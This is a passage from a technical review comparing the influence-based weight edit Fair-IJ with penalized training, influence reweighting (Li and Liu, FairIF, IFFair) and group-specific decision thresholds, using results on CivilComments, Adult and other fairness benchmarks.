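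Sattigeri and colleagues did not test the direct step along −r. An owner who took that step could still inspect the highest-scoring training examples, as when dropping whole points, because the scores come from r. The owner would lose only the ability to describe the edit as retraining without those examples, and that description is doubtful anyway (section 3).

The owner can also repeat the step, recomputing the gradients and the Hessian at the new weights each time. This is Newton's method for penalized training, so repeated editing is nearly the same as retraining. It usually converges in a few rounds, and each round should take about a second for the linear classifier on top of BERT, which has 770 weights and uses stored BERT outputs.

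### Results on toxic comments

The only detailed figures comparing the edit with penalized training come from CivilComments, using the groups and frozen BERT network described in section 5. Sattigeri and colleagues trained both classifiers with gap regularization and with HGR, at strengths of 0.2 and 1. The table gives averages over five seeds, with standard deviations for the gaps.

| Classifier and method | Odds: balanced accuracy | Odds gap | Parity: balanced accuracy | Parity gap |
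|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | | | | |
| Base model | 58.4 | 0.314 ± 0.026 | 58.4 | 0.246 ± 0.011 |
| Gap regularization, λ = 0.2 | 58.3 | 0.198 ± 0.006 | 58.3 | 0.149 ± 0.004 |
| Gap regularization, λ = 1 | 57.9 | 0.144 ± 0.010 | 56.9 | 0.071 ± 0.009 |
| HGR, λ = 0.2 | 56.9 | 0.209 ± 0.075 | 58.3 | 0.213 ± 0.002 |
| HGR, λ = 1 | 53.0 | 0.372 ± 0.015 | 58.1 | 0.149 ± 0.003 |
| Edit | 58.6 | 0.125 ± 0.011 | 57.1 | 0.011 ± 0.004 |
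| **Two hidden layers** | | | | |
| Base model | 59.3 | 0.326 ± 0.006 | 59.3 | 0.261 ± 0.003 |
| Gap regularization, λ = 0.2 | 59.0 | 0.166 ± 0.007 | 58.8 | 0.136 ± 0.010 |
| Gap regularization, λ = 1 | 57.9 | 0.144 ± 0.067 | 58.2 | 0.054 ± 0.028 |
| HGR, λ = 0.2 | 59.0 | 0.169 ± 0.007 | 59.1 | 0.240 ± 0.004 |
| HGR, λ = 1 | 54.0 | 0.339 ± 0.042 | 59.1 | 0.191 ± 0.002 |
| Edit | 59.8 | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 58.6 | 0.008 ± 0.004 |

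The edit leaves the smallest gap in all four comparisons. With two hidden layers, it leaves a demographic parity gap of 0.008 and has a balanced accuracy of 58.6, compared with 0.054 and 58.2 for gap regularization at full strength. For equalized odds, it also has the highest balanced accuracy, though it may simply flag more comments (section 5).

These figures come from the paper's appendix and differ from those in the main text's table. For the linear classifier and parity at λ = 1, the main table gives gap regularization a gap of 0.185 and a balanced accuracy of 57.5, while the appendix gives 0.071 and 56.9. The appendix is more believable, because a gap of 0.185 would mean the stronger penalty did worse than the weaker one. The main table also gives 59.1 instead of 57.9 for the larger classifier's balanced accuracy under the equalized odds penalty. The edit does better with either set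 of numbers, but its lead on the linear classifier's parity gap is much smaller in the appendix.

The standard deviations for accuracy also have a units problem, since they are probably printed as fractions while the accuracies are percentages. Some of those for the penalized models are as small as 0.001, which in percentage points would be less than the effect of classifying one more toxic comment correctly (about 0.005 points). If they are fractions, the 0.016 printed for the linear classifier with the stronger parity penalty means 1.6 points, and the gap between its balanced accuracy of 56.9 and the edit's 57.1 is well within one standard deviation.

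### Whether the penalties had a fair chance

The edit was the best of up to 280 candidates on the validation set, while each penalty was tried at two strengths. The larger search doesn't inflate the edit's score, because the table shows results on separate test comments, but the penalties might have done better with as many settings tried.

HGR needed more tuning. With two hidden layers, its stronger parity penalty removed 27% of the gap and lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a larger λ should have been tried. For equalized odds, λ = 1 was already far too high, because it left a larger gap than the base model had and removed more than half of the classifier's lead over chance. The two penalties multiply λ by different quantities, so the same two values would not necessarily suit both.

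Trying more values of λ would probably not have let gap regularization match the edit's parity gap on the network with two hidden layers. Its balanced accuracy had already fallen below the edit's while its gap was still several times larger, and raising λ further would normally lower accuracy again. If a parity gap of about 0.15 is acceptable, however, the milder penalty on the linear classifier lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points. Sattigeri and colleagues report no figure for an edit that stops at that gap.

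Comparing methods at equal disparity would settle such questions. One way to set this up is to use a grid search to find the smallest λ that brings the disparity under a chosen limit, as *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) does. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) also varies λ to train models at different levels of fairness. An owner could apply the same limit when choosing among the edit's 280 candidates.

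Moving along −r narrows the gap with the smallest increase in training loss, but that result concerns small changes. An edit could still beat penalized training in the table, which reports balanced accuracy and gaps on new comments. The edit may also have benefited from measuring the gap on 45,180 validation comments that the base model was not fitted to, since gap regularization can overfit the training data. An owner could give penalized training the same advantage by measuring M on separate data. Chuang and Mroueh mention earlier work that used two datasets in a similar way.

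Small batches are another possible cause. Suppose a batch contains four comments that mention Muslims, and predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of the four predictions then has a standard deviation of 0.1, so even a classifier with no gap would show an absolute difference of about 0.08 in a typical batch. Training can reduce this false gap only by making all predictions more alike, which harms accuracy. Chuang and Mroueh drew equal numbers from each group, 500 of each for Adult. Sattigeri and colleagues don't mention doing so.

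They also kept the version of each penalized model with the lowest validation loss, but chose the edit by its gap. This may have put the penalties at a disadvantage, because a model's gap can change a lot during training while its accuracy stays steady. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) saw this on tabular data and photographs in *FFB*, a benchmark based on 45,079 training runs. They got more stable gaps by stopping only after the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had become very small.

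Settings unrelated to fairness can also change which method performs best. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran seven training methods from that benchmark with different batch sizes, learning rates and network sizes. Han and colleagues had ranked a penalty called HSIC first, but on the Adult dataset, gap regularization did as well or better under some of the new settings. When each method used its best settings, several were competitive on almost every dataset. The edit's lead is based on one batch size and two strengths, so it is only moderate evidence that the edit is the better method.

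### Income data and newer benchmarks

On Adult and ACS Public Coverage, Sattigeri and colleagues compared the edit with FairMixup and HGR, this time choosing λ on the validation set. They report that the edit consistently produced lower disparities, but show the results only as graphs. They left gap regularization out of this comparison and FairMixup out of the one on toxic comments, so neither penalty was compared with the edit on both kinds of data.

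Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report results for gap regularization on Adult in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. They trained networks ten times with each of five penalties, using sex as the sensitive attribute. The last column shows the change in the equal opportunity gap, which here is the gap among people with high incomes.

| Penalty | What it compares or measures | Accuracy | Parity gap | Change in equal opportunity gap |
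|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.63 | 0.165 | |
| Gap regularization | Average predictions | 82.42 | 0.013 | +139% |
| MMD | Internal representations | 81.90 | 0.025 | +108% |
| HSIC | Dependence of predictions on sex | 82.89 | 0.027 | +119% |
| Prejudice Remover | Information about sex in the predictions | 81.81 | 0.007 | +48% |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | Whole distributions of predictions | 83.31 | 0.024 | −73% |

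Gap regularization reduces the parity gap to 0.013, about the same as the 0.01 that Sattigeri and colleagues reached with their edit. It loses 3.2 points of accuracy, a third of the network's gain over predicting a low income for everyone. The published results don't give the edit's accuracy in numbers, so we can't tell which method loses less. As the last column shows, four of the five penalties closed the parity gap but made the classifier less equal among high earners, and an edit aimed at parity could do the same.

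The loss of accuracy is much smaller on newer census data than on Adult. When Liu and colleagues predicted income from the American Community Survey, gap regularization reduced the gap between men and women from 0.103 to 0.010 and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. For race, the gap fell from 0.101 to 0.006 with no loss of accuracy. The gaps were smaller to begin with, which explains part of the difference. Even so, an owner who can retrain may lose little accuracy.

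The missing figures on Public Coverage have no such substitute. Han and colleagues included that task in their benchmark but found a racial gap of less than one percentage point and advised against using the task to study fairness. Sattigeri and colleagues started from a gap of 0.22 between Black and white Californians, so the two versions are hardly comparable.

A penalty also has to target the disparity it is meant to reduce. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) predicted income for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, using a penalty on the difference in accuracy between white and nonwhite people. The parity gap fell only from about 0.20 to 0.18 on the test data.

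Retraining may also require a different type of model. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) compared penalized neural networks with adjustments to the outputs of CatBoost, a model built from many decision trees. The networks did worse on Adult because even the best of them was far less accurate than CatBoost. They beat several of the adjustments on bank marketing data and did about as well on COMPAS. Fair-IJ would not work on a tree model either, since it needs a loss that is differentiable in the model's weights.

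### Computing time and control

A gap penalty hardly slows training. Ganesh and colleagues measured 1 minute 40 seconds on Adult both with and without gap regularization, and on Public Coverage 7 minutes 35 seconds with it and 7 minutes 20 seconds without. The added time comes from training a new model for each penalty strength λ. At 24 hours per run, trying ten strengths for a BERT classifier would take ten days on one graphics card. The penalized models in the table above took 80 runs. An edit takes only a few passes over the training data, plus predictions on the validation set for each candidate.

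For the two classifiers on top of BERT, though, the owner can avoid most of those 24 hours by storing BERT's outputs and reusing them. Running BERT once over the training and validation comments would take about seven minutes, judging by the three minutes Sattigeri and colleagues needed to process the test comments. The stored training outputs would take up roughly 0.8 gigabytes. The owner could then train a linear classifier at dozens of penalty strengths in the time Sattigeri and colleagues needed for one run.

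The edit's speed matters more for models that use trigger tokens, where stored outputs don't help. But the edit was least reliable on these models, and Sattigeri and colleagues did not train any of them with a fairness penalty. The edit would save the most time on a large network trained end to end, which they did not test.

Editing makes it easier to choose a trade-off, since all the candidates are available at once. With retraining, the right penalty strength λ is harder to guess. Han and colleagues found that a higher λ usually gives a smaller gap, but the relation can be uneven. When Liu and colleagues raised the strength of their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 on Adult, the gap fell from 0.067 to 0.028. Doubling the strength to 0.1 widened the gap.

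Constrained training replaces λ with a limit on the disparity and minimizes the loss subject to that limit. Kliachkin and colleagues compared the two approaches on income data from Virginia, with five categories of marital status as the groups. A well-tuned penalty did about as well as the constrained methods, but the results were sensitive to λ, and finding the right value took extra runs. The constrained methods were easier to control, especially SSL-ALM. An owner with a specific disparity limit and time to retrain may therefore prefer a constraint to either a penalty or an edit. None of the constrained methods is guaranteed to succeed for neural networks, and a model that meets the limit on the training data can still exceed it on new people.

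### Penalized fine-tuning after the edit

An owner can also combine the methods by editing first and then continuing to train with a penalty. Sattigeri and colleagues did this on Adult and Public Coverage with both FairMixup and HGR. They report that the combination often gave a substantially better trade-off than the same penalty alone, but they again show this only in graphs.

It is unclear why the edit helped. If the objective had a single minimum and training ran long enough, retraining would reach the same weights with or without the edit. But these networks have a hidden layer, so their objective can have several minima, and the edit may have moved the weights toward a better one. Training may also have stopped while the weights were still close to their edited values, in which case much of the benefit came from the edit itself.

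The combined method also received more training and used the validation set more than the penalty alone did. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the unedited base model with the same penalty for the same number of steps, but Sattigeri and colleagues do not report one. Fine-tuning also loses some of the edit's practical advantages, because the owner has to train again and needs group labels for the training data if the penalty measures the gap on that data.

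## Comparison with reweighting the data and with adjusting decision thresholds

An owner who can retrain the model may also keep the ordinary training objective and use the influence scores behind Fair-IJ to change how much each example counts. For an owner who can't retrain, an even simpler option is to keep the model's weights and change only the cutoff for predicting yes.

### Reweighting with a linear program

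In the same year as Fair-IJ, Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, gave each training point two scores: its influence $I_n$ on the gap and its influence $J_n$ on the validation loss. A linear program then chooses $d_n$, the amount to subtract from each point weight. With signs as in section 2, it solves

$$\min_{d}\;\sum_n d_n \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_n I_n d_n = \Delta, \qquad \sum_n J_n d_n \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le d_n \le 1$$

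Δ is the current gap, so the first constraint requires a predicted gap of zero. The second prevents any predicted rise in the validation loss, and the objective keeps the total reduction in point weights small. The owner then retrains with point weights of $1-d_n$. If no choice satisfies all the constraints, a fallback program minimizes the predicted gap while removing at most a set share of the data.

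In practice, Li and Liu's method keeps or drops nearly every example, although they describe the result as a soft downweighting. A linear program with two such constraints has an optimal solution in which at most two examples get a weight strictly between 0 and 1, and standard solvers normally return such a solution. When the loss constraint has no effect, the method drops the highest-scoring examples until the predicted gap reaches zero. This is Fair-IJ's ranking with k set by prediction instead of by search. Otherwise, it drops an example when $aI_n + bJ_n$ exceeds 1, for two constants a and b. It can therefore drop an example that helps accuracy if dropping others offsets the harm, whereas the loss-aware variant of Fair-IJ would keep that example.

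The claim that fairness can improve without hurting performance rests on a theorem. The theorem assumes that the training gradients span every direction in which the weights can move, and that the gradients of the gap and of the validation loss do not lie along the same line. Under these assumptions, some set of reductions $d_n$ lowers the predicted gap without raising the predicted validation loss. The proof starts from a direction that does both and finds values of $d_n$ that move the weights that way. Some of these values may be negative, but the training gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so adding a large enough constant to every $d_n$ makes them all positive without changing how the weights move. Dividing them all by a large enough number then brings them below 1.

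The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Dividing the amounts also shrinks the improvement, so the theorem doesn't establish how much of the gap can be closed without a tradeoff. Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients aren't parallel, whether or not any records are biased. The theorem also omits the curvature term, which matters most for larger changes (section 5).

Li and Liu tested logistic regressions on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset on crime in US communities. They also tested small networks on Adult and COMPAS, scoring and retraining only the last layer. They report that in most cases the gap between groups narrowed while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but they show this only in graphs. Their strongest claim is for equal opportunity. They accept that demographic parity can't be achieved without losing accuracy when the groups' true rates differ, as in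 Adult, where 31.2% of the men and 11.3% of the women have high incomes.

### What retraining corrects

Retraining avoids the linear estimate of the new weights. The new classifier minimizes the reweighted loss, so its owner can truthfully say that it never learned from the dropped examples. However, influence scores still determine which examples to drop, and Li and Liu note that these scores become less accurate when summed over many examples and that the smooth approximation of the disparity gap differs from the actual gap. In a check on the Adult dataset, the scores predicted with high precision how removing single examples would affect both the loss and equal opportunity. For groups of 250 examples, the predictions still correlated well with the actual effects, but the errors were larger.

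Suppose the lender in section 2's four-borrower example asks the program to halve the gap and ignores the validation loss. The program drops both borrowers who repaid, because their scores add up to exactly the required 0.15. Editing the model based on that choice gives θ = 0.15, as requested, but retraining without those two borrowers gives θ = 0. To reach 0.15 by retraining, the lender would have to request a 29% reduction in the gap instead. The program would then drop borrower (2, 1) and lower the point weight of (1, 1) to 0.88.

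Li and Liu correct for this in a similar way. One setting relaxes the target for the gap, and another demands some predicted improvement in the validation loss. For logistic regression on Adult, they ended up asking to close only half of the equal opportunity gap and a fifth of the parity gap. This is consistent with summed scores tending to underestimate the effect of removal, but they may also have wanted to protect accuracy. Each new pair of settings requires another training run, and a full search over the values they allow would take 50 runs. That hardly matters for a logistic regression, but for a large network it defeats the main reason to use influence scores, which is to avoid retraining.

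### FairIF and IFFair

Wang, Wu and He (2022), in *FairIF*, replaced the linear program with a least-squares problem. Let $G_1$ be the difference between the groups' true positive rates and $G_0$ the difference between their true negative rates. With $I_{1,n}$ and $I_{0,n}$ for a point's influence on each, and $\epsilon_n$ for the change in its point weight, FairIF minimizes

$$\Big(G_1 + \sum_n I_{1,n}\epsilon_n\Big)^2 + \Big(G_0 + \sum_n I_{0,n}\epsilon_n\Big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\epsilon\rVert$$

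The squared terms penalize overshooting as much as falling short, and the weights on data points can rise or fall. The owner then retrains on the reweighted data. Wang and colleagues emphasize that the method needs group labels only on a validation set, but the same is true of Li and Liu's algorithm.

They compared the two methods using logistic regression. The gap here is the equal opportunity gap.

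| Dataset | Accuracy: base model | Accuracy: Li and Liu | Accuracy: FairIF | Gap: base model | Gap: Li and Liu | Gap: FairIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 69.8 | 68.8 | 69.0 | 0.303 | 0.268 | 0.265 |
| German Credit | 75.5 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 0.041 | 0.107 | 0.024 |
| COMPAS | 68.1 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 0.220 | 0.163 | 0.218 |

Li and Liu's method reduced accuracy on all three datasets in this rerun, and on German Credit it more than doubled the gap. Both results are weak evidence, because German Credit has only 1,000 people and the base model for Adult is less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone.

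On photographs, FairIF barely changed accuracy. For classifying blond hair in CelebA, accuracy went from 95.41% to 95.37% while the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.498 to 0.315. With a tenth of the validation set, accuracy dropped to 93.17% and the gap fell only to 0.475, so the method needs a fair number of group labels. Some of the published figures can't be right. Wang and colleagues define the average odds gap as half the sum of the differences in true positive and true negative rates, so it can't be less than half the equal opportunity gap. For FairIF on CelebA they report 0.122, which is below the minimum of 0.157.

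*IFFair*, published in December 2025, estimates how removing each training example would change each group's total loss. One version gives the same reduced point weight to every example whose removal would help the disadvantaged group and hurt the other. A second version solves a linear program much like Li and Liu's, so it should also leave most point weights at 0 or 1. Both versions need group labels on the training data.

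The published algorithm sums gradients over each group's training examples. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients across both groups sum to zero, so the two groups' totals are exact opposites, and so are each example's two scores. Both versions therefore pick the same examples. If the software also measures utility on the training data, the limit on lost utility has almost no effect. Incomplete training or a penalty on the size of the weights would weaken this relation.

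The experiments test a logistic regression and a small neural network on seven datasets. For logistic regression, the linear-programming version cut the disparity by more than half in 19 of 28 combinations of dataset and measure. Several of the base logistic regression models were weak. Their accuracy was 70% on bank marketing data and 71% on law school data, compared with 97% and 91% for the network. The network's results are more informative and include two versions of Li and Liu's method.

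| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap | Adult: false positive gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity gap | COMPAS: false positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.2 | 0.193 | 0.113 | 62.0 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Li and Liu, aimed at parity | 84.2 | 0.168 | 0.056 | 61.0 | 0.103 | 0.053 |
| Li and Liu, aimed at false positives | 84.0 | 0.160 | 0.021 | 61.2 | 0.111 | 0.044 |
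| IFFair | 84.1 | 0.173 | 0.067 | 61.7 | 0.084 | 0.027 |

IFFair does better on COMPAS, and Li and Liu's method does better on Adult. In this rerun, their claim of improving fairness with almost no loss of accuracy holds up on Adult, but the parity gap shrinks only modestly. All three reweighted networks still have a gap of at least 0.16, whereas Fair-IJ's edit reduced a similar gap to 0.01. The edit had no limit on how much accuracy it could lose, so the difference is probably due more to how much of the gap each method tried to close than to editing versus retraining.

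None of these three studies includes Fair-IJ, and Sattigeri and colleagues left out methods that change the training data. The closest to a direct comparison is Chen and colleagues' trial on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute (section 6). Reweighting by influence and retraining kept slightly more accuracy than their edit but left more counterfactual bias. Like editing, reweighting by influence is vulnerable to a dishonest trainer, who can manipulate the scores (section 4).

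### Changing the outputs instead

Group-specific thresholds go back to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. Even with only its yes/no decisions, the lender in section 1 can close its equalized odds gap completely by reversing a random one in 11 approvals in group A and one in 11 rejections in group B. Both groups then have approval rates of 72.7% for good borrowers and 18.2% for bad ones, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 76.4%.

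If the lender has the predicted probabilities, it can move each group's threshold instead, which usually loses less accuracy. Making the error rates exactly equal may still require some random decisions, because there may be no pair of thresholds that gives both groups the same error rates. Allowing a small gap can avoid the randomness.

Score transformation, or FST, changes the predicted probabilities themselves. It looks for the best transformation that keeps the disparity within a limit, measured by either demographic parity or equalized odds. Sattigeri and colleagues recalibrated the probabilities first to improve its performance.

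They compared their edit with both methods on Adult and ACS Public Coverage, starting from the same trained network. They report that the edit consistently left smaller disparities. Applying thresholds or FST to the edited network often gave a substantially better trade-off than applying them to the original network. These results appear only as points on graphs.

The first finding is a little surprising for equalized odds, since thresholds can equalize the groups' error rates exactly on the validation set. The gap that remains on new people comes mostly from sampling noise. Adult's validation set has only about 400 high-earning women, so an estimate of their true positive rate can easily be off by 2.5 percentage points. The same noise affects the edit. The second finding would mean either that the edit improved the underlying predictions or that using two methods closed more of the gap,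 and a graph of a few points isn't enough to tell which.

The methods also have different requirements:

| Method | Needed to build the classifier | Needed for each new case |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Weights, training data, group labels on validation data | The usual inputs |
| Li and Liu, FairIF | Training data, group labels on validation data, a new training run | The usual inputs |
| IFFair | Training data with group labels, a new training run | The usual inputs |
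| Group thresholds | Predictions, true labels and group labels on validation data | The usual inputs and the person's group |

The last column gives the best reason to edit the weights in lending, where the lender may not know an applicant's group or may not be allowed to use it. That reason is weaker for toxic comments, because a moderator's program could often detect mentions of Muslims from the text. Adjusting thresholds would therefore have been a practical baseline on CivilComments, but Sattigeri and colleagues did not try it there.

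### Thresholds on the most accurate model

Papers on fairness methods often report that their methods outperform adjusting decision thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that two errors have distorted these comparisons.

Comparing methods at different levels of disparity can be misleading. Researchers usually set thresholds for exact equality, while most other methods leave some gap between groups and so keep more accuracy. Popular software lacked an efficient way to set thresholds that leave a chosen gap, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program to do it. The program also answers a complaint by Sattigeri and colleagues that adjusting outputs gives no control over the trade-off between accuracy and disparity.

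The other error is to compare methods that start from different base models. If a new method uses a better network than the baseline, the improvement may come from the network. Unprocessing corrects for this by taking a classifier trained to be fair and giving each group the threshold that maximizes accuracy, with no limit on the gap between groups. The resulting accuracy shows how good the underlying predictions are.

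Suppose an ordinary classifier is 85% accurate with a gap of 0.20, and a fairness-trained classifier is 82% accurate with a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fairness-trained classifier's accuracy only to 84%, its predictions are worse than the ordinary classifier's. We would then expect the ordinary classifier to be at least 82% accurate when its thresholds are set for a gap of 0.05. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate within each group, the same threshold gives the highest accuracy for every group, so unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model.

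Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each dataset, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method. The model types were boosted decision trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data, picked the most accurate, and set its thresholds for every level of disparity in steps of 0.01. They measured disparity as the largest difference between any two groups in true or false positive rates. They trained 11,000 models in total, across 11 scenarios on six datasets with 49,000 to 2.3 million people, which took 20,526 hours of processor time.

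In every scenario, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. That model always used boosted trees. On three of the five census datasets it had been trained with a fairness method, so such training can improve the predictions even when thresholds are adjusted afterwards. Setting the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the predictions were available, while one of the training methods took ten times as long as ordinary training.

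The result has a theoretical basis. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's predictions are close to the best possible in squared error, adjusting its outputs produces a classifier that is close to optimal among all those with equal error rates across groups. Other researchers have constructed exceptions, which Li and Liu cite as a reason to prefer reweighting. Cruz and Hardt found none in their data, though the confidence intervals on the smallest dataset were wide. They tested only tabular data, not text or images, and boosted trees probably come close to the best possible predictions on tabular data. They also studied equalized odds rather than demographic parity.

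### What this implies for an edit

The study covered two methods that change the data and three that change training. It didn't include influence-based editing or reweighting, so it doesn't directly refute Fair-IJ. But its results put the burden of proof on anyone who recommends an edit for tabular data when the group is known at prediction time. An edit moves the weights away from the best fit to the training data, and there is little reason to expect this to improve predictions. If a logistic regression takes the group as an input, changing the weight on that input has exactly the same effect as moving one group's threshold. Changing the other weights too may reduce accuracy without any benefit.

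An owner can check this without retraining by unprocessing the edited classifier on validation data. If the unprocessed classifier is less accurate than the base model, adjusting the base model's thresholds will probably work at least as well as the edit. If it is more accurate, the edit has improved the predictions, and it makes sense to adjust thresholds on top of the edit. Sattigeri and colleagues could have run this test on their existing networks to see whether their combined results reflect better predictions.

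Li and Liu, FairIF and IFFair leave the same question open because none of them compares its results with group-specific thresholds. Newer benchmarks haven't answered it either. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) tests seven methods, including group-specific thresholds, on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute with five random seeds each, but none of the seven uses influence scores. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) examines only thresholds, across eight evaluations in different domains.
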